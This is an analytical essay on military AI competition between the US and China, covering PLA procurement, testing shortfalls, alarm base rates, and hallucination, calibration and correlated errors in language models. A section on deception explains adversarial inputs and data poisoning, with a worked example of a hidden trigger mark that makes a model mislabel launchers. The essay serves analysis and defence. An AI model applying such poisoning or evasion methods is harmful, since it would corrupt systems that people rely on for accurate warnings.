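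The August request is perhaps the most revealing about decision-making because it is so ordinary. The tasks are similar to those American staffs give to language models, and handing over many of them would save time even if nobody trusted the model with a military judgement. Another, more ambitious request was for a DeepSeek-enabled command system for a group of unmanned vehicles.

McFaul and Bresnick use these documents to argue for tighter American export controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has taken the opposite view, saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The tenders show that PLA units kept asking for these chips but not how many they received, and many other tenders require domestic technology. Neither side can therefore settle how much the PLA depends on American hardware.

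A tender is a request, so it doesn't show whether any company delivered a working product. Contract awards are somewhat better evidence, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. It found that state-owned companies led, but that smaller and newer private vendors also appeared to play a substantial part. These vendors give the PLA a route to civilian technology, which Beijing has encouraged under a policy called military-civil fusion. The awards still don't establish that officers use the products, or that the products perform well under attack.

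### What China can already do

The clearest public demonstrations come from private companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* reported in April 2026 on two Hangzhou firms that use AI and open data to track American forces. One, MizarVision, holds a certificate that PLA suppliers must have. Before the American campaign against Iran, images credited to the firm showed two aircraft carrier groups in transit and the number and types of aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The other, Jing'an Technology, claimed to have tracked more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 movements within a few days.

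Much like the first stages of Maven, these firms seem to use software to search satellite images and combine the results with ship and flight data. But a carrier trying to hide during a war over Taiwan would be far harder to find than an air base, which can't move, or the many ships and aircraft that broadcast their positions in peacetime. A person in China's private defence industry told the Inquirer that MizarVision had no real-time access to American imagery. Jing'an published what it called a recording of two American stealth bombers talking to each other, then deleted it. American officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese companies could intercept such communications.

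Some analysts suspect that the firms' publicity is meant to impress. The American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, surprised Beijing, although MizarVision claims to have tracked the build-up months in advance. Both could be true, because a firm can count ships correctly without knowing what their commanders intend.

There is less evidence about the PLA's own systems. CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024) reproduces a July 2024 statement by Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the same Washington centre, that none of the PLA's lethal power appeared to have meaningful autonomy from AI. China's September 2025 parade featured drones and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. But a parade can't show how well the software works, and autonomous aircraft reveal little about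 what a headquarters uses to make decisions.

Reports of AI in Chinese command posts need particular caution. 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, a reposted news item, reported that the PLA had deployed an AI agent to assist battalion commanders, but the scene it described was a simulated amphibious assault. NBR judges that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces because they lack reliable information. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the PLA is experimenting widely and that Chinese companies can do some of the tracking it wants, at least in peacetime.

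### Doubts among Chinese officers and engineers

Chinese specialists have described many of the obstacles themselves. Bresnick's 2024 study drew on 130 Chinese-language journal articles about military AI from 2020 to 2022, focusing on the 59 that discussed barriers to using it. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of these, and defence industry engineers or researchers wrote 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead.

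Chinese military writers see a lack of good data as an obstacle to AI. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still keeps some of its data on paper. Others worried that the PLA has no combat data to train its systems on because it has not fought a recent war. Exercises can supply some data, but they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, so a model trained on them may behave differently in battle. Even a war would not fully solve the problem, because confusion and enemy deception make sensor data hard to label. China's lack of combat experience, which is one reason its planners want AI, also makes it harder to build AI that works.

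The authors also distrusted models whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A commander who receives a recommendation without an explanation may reject good advice or, as some warned, rely too heavily on bad advice. One article applied this concern to early warning and nuclear command. Several authors also worried about distribution shift, in which a model faces conditions that differ from its training data.

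The articles also discuss ways an enemy could deceive a system, including camouflage, false targets and "adversarial samples", which are inputs designed to make a model err. An enemy could also corrupt the training data or tamper with the algorithm. Some experts pointed out that a military can't be sure whether an adversary is already inside its network, so it would not know whether to trust its own information. This is a problem for a doctrine that depends on superior information.

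Some of them also feared that people might be unable to control AI systems fully, and that errors or cyberattacks could start or widen a war. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites expected emerging technologies to harm strategic stability, for example by encouraging pre-emptive strikes, and a few feared attacks on nuclear forces. He wrote in an article summarised in CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* that many Chinese defence experts worried about rapid and uncontrollable escalation.

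Testing might reduce some of these risks, but the authors found it inadequate. They complained of high costs and a lack of standards, and argued that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. They also wanted the PLA to test components separately and together, since a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm.

These articles have limits as evidence. Bresnick does not claim that their authors influence the PLA's decisions, and many of them may not know about its most advanced work. His search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so he probably found more articles about danger than a search for AI and logistics would have. The articles also predate DeepSeek and today's language models, so complaints that AI can handle only narrow tasks are out of date, but the lack of combat data and the threat of deception remain problems.

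There is also a bias in the other direction, because Chinese authors can damage their careers by criticising the PLA openly. Those who do so probably take the problem seriously, and others may keep quiet. Bresnick therefore also counts recommendations as signs of weakness. If an author urges China to develop better sensors, Bresnick infers that the current ones fall short. This is often reasonable, though an author can also recommend improving something that already works well.

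### Whether Beijing is simply racing

American officials often present China as a competitor that will adopt AI as fast as it can. There is good evidence for part of this. The tenders are numerous and their deadlines short, and an assessment quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China’s PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* says that China understands the need to be a "first mover (or close follower)" in battlefield generative AI. Even the sceptical scholars in Bresnick's study, who call AI a "double-edged sword", appear to favour developing it because they think success would give the PLA its best chance of winning. They also believe that the United States leads, which gives them another reason to hurry, just as fear of China gives Washington one.

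But many Chinese experts treat reliability as a condition of military success, since soldiers will not use equipment they don't trust. Kane and Chaudhry made the same argument about the Pentagon. At least one Chinese expert urged caution in applying military AI, and another argued for restricting its use. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) also described China's plans for intelligentization as uncertain and facing obstacles at home and abroad.

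The small trial contracts fit either account. A military in a hurry would buy many prototypes quickly, and so would a careful one that wanted to find out what fails before spending more. Telling the two apart would require knowing how long the PLA tests a system after delivery, who can reject it, and whether commanders may rely on it in a crisis. Tenders give suppliers' deadlines, but the public record does not show whether the PLA has ever held back a decision-support system because it was unreliable.

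## How competition shortens the time for checking

A military that values accuracy and distrusts its software can still check its output less than it would like, because the enemy may act in the meantime. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this happens.

### When to stop checking

Suppose the neighbour's software in the earlier example reports that the missing launchers have dispersed to fire. Staff can order another satellite pass, compare radio intercepts or ask an ally, and each check might reveal that the report is false. Let p0 be the chance that the picture is false at the start, and k the rate at which checking removes errors. After t minutes, the chance of acting on a false picture is

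p0·e^(−kt)

With p0 = 0.4 and k = 0.1 per minute, the chance of error starts at 40 percent and halves about every seven minutes. The first seven minutes of checking lower it by about 20 percentage points, and the next seven by only about 10.

Acting on a false picture costs C, for example the consequences of bombing launchers that were only in a repair shed. Each minute of delay costs d, because launchers that really have dispersed become harder to find. The staff wants the lowest expected total of the two:

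C·p0·e^(−kt) + d·t

It should keep checking as long as another minute prevents more expected loss than it costs. The best checking time is therefore

t = (1/k)·ln(kCp0/d)

and the error the staff then accepts is d/(kC). Only the ratio of d to C matters, so nobody has to put a price on either. If a minute of delay costs a thousandth as much as an error (d/C = 0.001 per minute), the staff should check for 36.9 minutes and accept a 1 percent chance of error.

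### What a rival changes

Now suppose the other side gets a faster headquarters, and this doubles the harm from each minute of delay. The best checking time falls to 30 minutes and the accepted error rises to 2 percent, even though the staff is as careful as before.

This can leave both sides worse off. Suppose half of the new delay cost comes from the situation itself and half from falling behind the rival. If both sides take seven minutes longer, neither falls behind, so neither incurs the second half. But a staff that decides alone can't count on the other side to wait. The table gives one side's expected cost as a percentage of C.

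| | Rival checks for 37 minutes | Rival checks for 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff checks for 37 minutes | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Own staff checks for 30 minutes | 4.3 | 5.0 |

Each side loses less by choosing thirty minutes, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose it and lose 5.0 each, although they would lose only 4.7 each if both took longer. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The losses differ by only 0.3, but the chance that at least one side acts on a false picture rises from about 2 percent to about 4 percent, if their errors are independent. The table leaves out the harm a mistaken strike does to the country it hits.

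AI might seem to solve the problem by making checks faster. The next table shows what happens if it doubles k.

| Case | Checking time | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| No fast rival, no AI | 36.9 minutes | 1% |
| Fast rival, no AI | 30 minutes | 2% |
| No fast rival, AI doubles k | 21.9 minutes | 0.5% |
| Fast rival, AI doubles k | 18.4 minutes | 1% |
| Fast rival, staff wrongly believes that AI doubles k | 18.4 minutes | About 6.3% |

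Without the rival, AI would have cut the error from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and saved 15 minutes. But the pressure to decide faster than the rival leads to trading that gain in accuracy for more speed, which returns the error to 1 percent, its level before AI.

The last case is the most worrying because the staff would have done better without the software. It stops after 18.4 minutes because it thinks only a 1 percent chance of error remains, but the real chance is more than three times what it would have accepted without AI. It gains 2.3 percent of C by saving 11.5 minutes but loses 4.3 percent to the extra errors. A staff could easily make this mistake if it had learned to trust the system in exercises where nobody was trying to fool it.

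The model overstates the value of checking in one respect, because it assumes that enough checking will reveal every error. If the enemy has built good decoys, a second photograph of them may add nothing. In the model, the harm from a possible error can also outweigh the pressure of competition. If the error becomes ten times as harmful, the best checking time grows by 23 minutes. This is one way fear of a mistake can make leaders more cautious.

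### Why restraint in testing looks like falling behind

Defence ministries face the same choice when they decide how long to test a system before fielding it, but they know even less about the rival. A satellite can photograph new aircraft on a runway, but not the test records of their software. If one military tests a system for six months before fielding it, the other sees at most that the system is not yet in the field. Officials who argue for those trials can't prove that the rival is running similar ones.

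Officials may well assume that a rival isn't testing its systems thoroughly. The US National Security Commission on AI thought Russia and China would probably test theirs less rigorously than the United States. The commission still wanted thorough American testing, but an official in a hurry could use the same guess to argue for less. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) warned of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries field accident-prone systems because they want to have them first.

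Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled this trade-off in a race between two states. A state's performance is its capability minus what it invests in safety. For example, a state with a capability of 2 that invests 0.9 in safety performs at 1.1, and if it wins, the technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster for both states. If it cuts safety to 0.6, it performs at 1.4, but the chance of disaster if it wins rises to 40 percent.

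They found that such races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide them. When states learn each other's capability, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Overall, openness makes the race safer unless small leads are highly decisive. The model deals with hidden capability rather than hidden testing, but the two are connected, because a government that can't see whether a rival's system works may count an unreliable one as a lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Fudenberg and Koh's newer model of two firms, in which hidden capabilities also make it harder to keep to a moderate pace.

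How people behave in such a race is less clear. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward. Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

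The researchers expected a higher risk to make players more careful, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. The most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this result was significant in only one of two full versions of the analysis. These findings need repeating, since the researchers looked for them after their planned hypotheses had failed. Every player was also in a race, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. But if the pattern holds, real decision-makers may be less careful than the imaginary staff in the checking model, who check longer when an error would do more harm.

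Falling behind doesn't always make a state rush. In the strategic model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that trails its rival and is not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. The same is true when the two states are only moderately hostile.

### How much of the haste comes from rivalry

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". It orders its AI office to rank a wide group of projects by speed and impact, and says that future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Projects within the department therefore compete with each other as well as with China. Adding three months of testing may lower a manager's ranking at once, while skipping it may have no consequences for the manager until the system fails.

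The Pentagon has also reduced its capacity to test weapons in general. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the independent office that oversees operational tests of major weapons. He presented the cut as a way to save $300 million a year, but also said that redundant functions were affecting the Pentagon's ability to deploy systems rapidly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. As a result, according to Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), weapons have reached troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

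The GAO's October audit surveyed officials from ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so these answers may improve.

Rivalry with China can't explain all of this. The Pentagon's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had prevented meetings. Scharre's main example of skipped testing, the V-22 Osprey aircraft, also had little to do with a foreign competitor. Under schedule pressure,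 the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. The condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline. A military that already tends to cut tests for budgetary reasons will find it easy to cut them to keep up with China.

There is also a good argument for fielding systems quickly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that the Pentagon could plausibly overtake China by being quicker to learn, to integrate and to replace what does not work. Troops find faults that laboratories miss. Finding faults through use works well for software that sorts supply requests, where a user soon notices a mistake and a developer can correct it. It works much less well for software that warns of an attack, because real attacks are rare and the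 software's first serious test may be a crisis.

### Which decisions have a clock

Some decisions have to be fast. If a ship detects a missile 30 kilometres away flying at 300 metres per second, the crew has 100 seconds to respond. In the checking model, the best checking time falls to zero once a minute of delay does 4 percent as much harm as an error, and the harm from delay is well above that level when a missile is so close. Scharre says the speed of combat already requires automation in a few limited areas, such as defending ships, bases and vehicles against incoming rockets and missiles. He is more worried about armed forces extending automation to broader areas of war.

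Many political decisions have no such deadline. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a blockade six days after he and his advisers learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government can often take that long to decide on an ultimatum or a sanction.

The danger is that the deadline in a military plan becomes the deadline for a political decision. An adviser might tell the neighbour's leader that she has one hour to strike the missing launchers before they move again. That deadline applies only to the plan to strike, and she could choose a plan without it, such as moving her own ships out of range. Scharre describes a more extreme case, in which armed forces operate faster than their own political leaders can decide, and the leaders struggle to limit or end the fighting. He compares this to the "flash crashes" that automated trading has helped cause on financial markets. Regulators can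 force every trader to pause, but no regulator can force rival states to.

### Whether speed strengthens deterrence

Ved Shinde argues that speed could also weaken deterrence in *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, a short Lowy Institute opinion piece from September 2026. He discusses a thought experiment by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, in which the American ships blockading Cuba fire automatically at any Soviet ship that crosses the line. In theory this would strengthen deterrence, because Moscow would have to choose between war and peace. But Moscow might have thought the automatic weapons were a bluff, or a technical failure might have made them fire by accident. Shinde believes deterrence depends on the human ability to see an opponent's point of view and step back.

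Shinde asserts this more than he demonstrates it, but there is a logical case for it. A deterrent threat includes a promise not to attack an opponent that holds back. A headquarters that checks too little may attack one that did hold back, and an opponent that expects this has less reason to do so. Speed can also help deterrence. If American forces could find an invasion fleet within minutes, Beijing would have less hope of taking Taiwan. Shinde's argument is therefore stronger for the decision to open fire than for how quickly forces can find and hit an attacker once a war has begun.

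### Whether it is an "arms race"

The January strategy uses the phrase "AI arms race", which many specialists think is wrong. Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which rival states in an arms race raise their military spending by more than 10 percent a year instead of the usual 4 to 5. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 financial year, or about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition".

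The 2020 estimate is out of date. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and its companion platform for 2027, almost half the 2020 estimate for all military AI research. But Wallace's test concerns total military spending, so even a large rise in AI spending might not meet it.

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. This fits the checking model well, because one state's faster headquarters makes delay more harmful to the other side, even if that state only wants to defend itself. He accepts that biologists also use "arms race" more loosely, for predators and prey that both evolve to run faster without either gaining an advantage. In that sense, a competition in speed could well be an arms race.

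Other critics object to the word "race". An essay in Lawfare argues that an AI arms race has no finish line, short of a pre-emptive conquest of the rival. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, adds that there are so many ways to measure who is ahead that a selective writer could support any story. Kane and Chaudhry think the outcome of the competition depends on integrating AI broadly rather than fielding it first. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes a more basic objection about AI in general. Calling it a race implies that going fast helps the runner, and she doubts that this is clearly true even for a selfish runner.

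Calling the competition a race can affect what each side expects. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows this with a simple payoff table for the race to build AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task, and the logic also applies to military competition. If racing alone brings a large advantage, each state should race whatever the other does. If it brings no advantage over mutual restraint, a state has reason to race only when it expects its rival to. In that case, a government that announces a race may cause one by leading its rival to expect it. Scharre also advises governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race" because it encourages other states to take shortcuts in testing. The Pentagon's strategy is public, so Chinese planners can also read its claim that speed wins.

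## How AI removes one uncertainty and adds another

How long a staff should spend checking a report depends on how often the software behind it is wrong. In the checking model, the staff knew this error rate or, at worst, had misjudged it. In a war, nobody would know it precisely, and this is the uncertainty AI adds.

### What AI does reduce

AI also removes some uncertainty. A launcher may be visible in a satellite image that nobody has opened or that a tired analyst misread. The report that explains where it went may be unread on another agency's server. Software can search every image, put the promising ones first and summarize the unread reports. Project Maven started with this kind of work and went from training algorithms to live use in under a year, according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*.

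Users can confirm such gains most easily when the task is narrow. Probasco and colleagues mention a tool that works out from an image what an observer, such as a sniper, could see from a given point. A soldier can stand at that point and check. Mistakes do little harm when the software only sets the order in which an analyst reviews material. If it picks 50 images out of 10,000 and 40 of them show empty car parks, the analyst loses a few minutes, whereas a false warning of an attack can do far more harm.

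### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the neighbour in the missile-launcher example installs a system that watches for an attack. An attack is under way in 1 of every 1,000 cases the system assesses. The system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other cases. Over 100,000 cases, it would on average detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise 999 false alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
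|---|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No attack | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so an alarm is right about 9 percent of the time. The system makes few mistakes per case, but there are so many cases without an attack that the false alarms still outnumber the real ones by ten to one. If p is the share of cases with an attack, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

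pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

The system is still useful. An alarm raises the estimated chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11, and silence lowers it to about 1 in 99,000. A leader who knew these figures would respond to an alarm by checking again rather than by striking.

But she would have to know F. An alarm is right about 50 percent of the time if the false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent, but only about 1 percent of the time if the rate is 10 percent. If her testers can say only that the rate is somewhere between the two, she can't tell where in that range of 1 to 50 percent the chance of an attack lies when the alarm sounds. Before she bought the system, she didn't know whether an attack was coming, and now she also doesn't know how much an alarm should change her estimate.

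The system's silence has the same weakness. If the enemy finds a way to hide half its attacks, the chance of an attack when the system gives no warning rises from 1 in 99,000 to about 1 in 2,000, but the screen looks the same.

The formula also depends on p, which rises in a crisis. If an attack is under way in 1 case out of 10, about 92 percent of the original system's alarms are right. The leader's estimate of how close her rival is to war therefore matters as much as the quality of the software, which can't provide that estimate.

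### Why the failure rate in war is hard to know

To be 95 percent confident that a system detects at least 99 percent of attacks, testers would need to run it on 299 attacks without a miss. To be equally confident that its false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.1 percent, they would need to run it on about 3,000 periods with no attack, without a false alarm. Data from periods with no attack is easy to collect, but no country has a record of 299 missile attacks by one enemy with its current equipment. Testers therefore have to simulate the attacks, and the result measures how well the system detects simulated attacks.

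Militaries had this problem before AI. Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models had ever been adequately validated.

The figures of 299 and 3,000 are also valid only if the cases in the war resemble those in the test. When they don't, the problem is called distribution shift, and careful engineering can make it worse. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustments fits the system more closely to the test area, so it may do badly in East Asia even though its training data covered similar terrain.

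An enemy can deliberately exploit a system's weaknesses, a difficulty that most civilian engineers don't face. Suppose one kind of camouflage defeats the system and appears in 1 percent of the test cases. An enemy who discovers this will use it on every launcher, raising the failure rate from 1 percent in testing to 100 percent in the war.

Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. The Pentagon wants to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release, so its staffs may have little experience with one model before the next arrives. In *Artificial Intelligence And War*, Kuntz (2025) concluded that the Defense Department lacked tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms would be. The White House has since ordered standard testing methods, but better methods can't create the missing wartime data.

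### Unfamiliar conditions, deception and poisoned data

An image-recognition model can learn accidental patterns from its training pictures, such as the angle of the camera. In *Policy Roundtable*, a collection of essays from about 2020 by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, the engineer Missy Cummings reproduces a test of such a model. The test showed the model a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck in a 3D simulator, first in normal poses and then in unusual ones. The model's labels for the unusual poses included punching bag, parachute and bobsled. A child would recognise a school bus on its side. Newer models may well pass this test, but vehicles in a war end up burnt, half-buried and under nets, and nobody can list all the conditions in advance.

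Attackers use deceptive inputs to exploit the same weakness on purpose. They make small changes to an object, measure how each one affects the software's score, and keep those that push it towards the wrong label. Horowitz and colleagues cite a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that altered a model of a turtle so that a vision algorithm reliably classified it as a rifle. An inflatable tank may deceive both the software and the analyst, but anyone who looked at a picture of the turtle would notice the error. It is more dangerous when a painted pattern keeps the software from marking a real launcher, because no analyst then has a reason to look. ARI warns that methods like these, together with electronic warfare, can make a military's reliance on autonomy a vulnerability for its enemy to target.

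In data poisoning, the attacker interferes earlier, by slipping bad examples into the material a model learns from. For example, an enemy might plant pictures of launchers with a certain mark painted on them and label the pictures "lorry". The finished model would still recognise unmarked launchers and pass its tests, because the testers would have no pictures with the mark. It would fail only once the enemy painted the mark on its real launchers. The American intelligence community's research agency has funded a programme, TrojAI, to detect models poisoned in this way.

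The public cases of poisoning are cruder. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in March 2016, after users fed it abuse and got it to post racist messages. A military that found a poisoned model would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of well-known military cases is weak evidence that there have been none.

### How often language models invent facts

A language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false. Researchers call the invented content hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes text that conflicts with a document the user supplied from text that has no support in the model's training data. In a headquarters, a summary that puts a ship in a port none of the fifty reports mentions would be an error of the first kind, and a description of an enemy brigade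 that doesn't exist would be an error of the second. The paper treats outdated answers as a separate problem. For example, a model trained on data up to September 2023 might name the Tokyo Games as the latest Summer Olympics. That was true when the training data ended, and newer documents would correct it.

Researchers asked 13 models, all from 2024, the same 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to answer only 4 percent of them and got 45 percent of the rest wrong. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model got 27 percent of its answers wrong, but it declined 57 percent of the questions. Of all the questions, GPT-4o answered 53 percent correctly and Llama 32 percent.

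Newer models do much better on some tests. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. In November 2025 this rate was 81 percent for GPT-5 and 64 percent for xAI's Grok 4, and both answered 39 percent of all questions correctly. By April 2026 the lowest rate of any model on this test was 17 percent, and the best accuracy was 57 percent. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists a lowest rate of 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and a best accuracy of 68 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The latest version uses different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

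A low rate on this test can still be misleading. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26 percent in 2025, but it answered only 16 percent of the questions correctly. Leaving partial answers aside, about 58 percent of the answers it gave were wrong, slightly more than the 56 percent for GPT-5. An officer reading an answer wants to know how likely it is to be false, which, as with the alarm, depends on how often the model is asked questions it can't answer.

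Harder tests show less progress. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations of several turns about law, medicine, research and coding, starting from 950 questions. Models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and another model read the sources to check the claims. In coding, the test looked for invented software instead. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, made unsupported claims about 60 percent of the time without web search and about 30 percent with it. Errors increased in later turns because the models built on their earlier mistakes. Often the source was real but did not contain the detail the model cited it for. An analyst who checks only that a cited intelligence report exists would miss this kind of error.

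Programmers face a similar problem when a model recommends a software package that doesn't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five recent models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned. The lowest rate was the same as that of the best 2024 model in an earlier study. An attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent.

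None of these tests used military reports, and several were deliberately difficult, so their percentages don't predict error rates in a headquarters. Error rates in the tests ranged from 4 to 60 percent, depending on the model, the task and the definition of an error, so a staff would have to measure the rate on its own work.

### Whether a stated confidence can be trusted

Users could tolerate errors if they knew which outputs to doubt. This requires calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that two models which are both right 90 percent of the time are not interchangeable. One may give every answer with high confidence, while the other gives low confidence for most of its wrong answers, so staff know which answers to check first. None of the model reports the paper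 examined included a measure of calibration.

Independent researchers measure models' calibration, often with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better. A model that is 90 percent confident in a wrong answer scores 0.81, while one that is 60 percent confident scores 0.36. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions this way. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a baseline that guessed at random but stated its confidence correctly, and two beat the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally improved the scores, but newer models were not always better.

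Part of the overconfidence comes from how companies turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that training a model to follow instructions harms its calibration, and that the chat format makes this worse. The six models they tested assigned up to 26 percent more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

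A model's stated confidence can also be useless as a guide to whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on attributing a text to an author by age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. This is one narrow task, but inferring something about a person from their writing is closer to intelligence work than answering a trivia question is.

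A more encouraging result comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its estimates still helped to rank the problems. When a problem it settled was paired with one it did not, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Such a ranking is enough for an analyst deciding which images to open first, but a leader deciding whether to strike needs the probability itself.

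A warning system that is perfectly calibrated for peacetime can give the wrong probability in a crisis, even if it works as designed. Suppose the neighbour's system displays "9 percent" with each alarm, which is correct in peacetime. In the crisis described above, where attacks are a hundred times more common, the correct figure is 92 percent. The staff also can't simply ask a language model to justify its figure. CSET warns that these models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate the justification.

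### Why a second system may not help

The natural response to an unreliable alarm is to add a second one. If the neighbour buys another system with the same error rates, and the two err independently, both will raise a false alarm in only one of every 10,000 quiet cases. When both sound, an attack is then under way about 91 percent of the time. If both have the same fault, the second alarm adds no information, so the figure stays at 9 percent. The table also shows cases between these extremes.

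| Chance that the second system repeats a false alarm of the first | Chance that two alarms mean an attack |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% (same fault) | 9% |

A small overlap between the two systems' false alarms is enough to cause most of the loss in reliability. If the second system repeats just one in ten of the first one's false alarms, the correlation between their false alarms is only about 0.09, yet an alarm from both systems has no better than an even chance of being real.

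Language models' errors overlap much more than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

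One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A military could buy products from two vendors without knowing that they make nearly identical mistakes. The researchers also used one model to grade others. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct when it made the same mistakes. A military staff that used one language model to check another would likewise miss mistakes that both models make.

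Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked at forecasts, which are closer to what a warning system produces. He put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes". If "yes" means that an attack is coming, three systems with this tendency could all raise the alarm over the same harmless event.

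The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. Two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never shared any data, because their errors would depend only on the outcome. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that agreement can look excessive just because some questions are hard for everyone. This matters for explaining why models agree, but it is less reassuring to the neighbour's leader. She is misled whether her two systems make the same mistake because they share training data or because the decoys are hard to identify.

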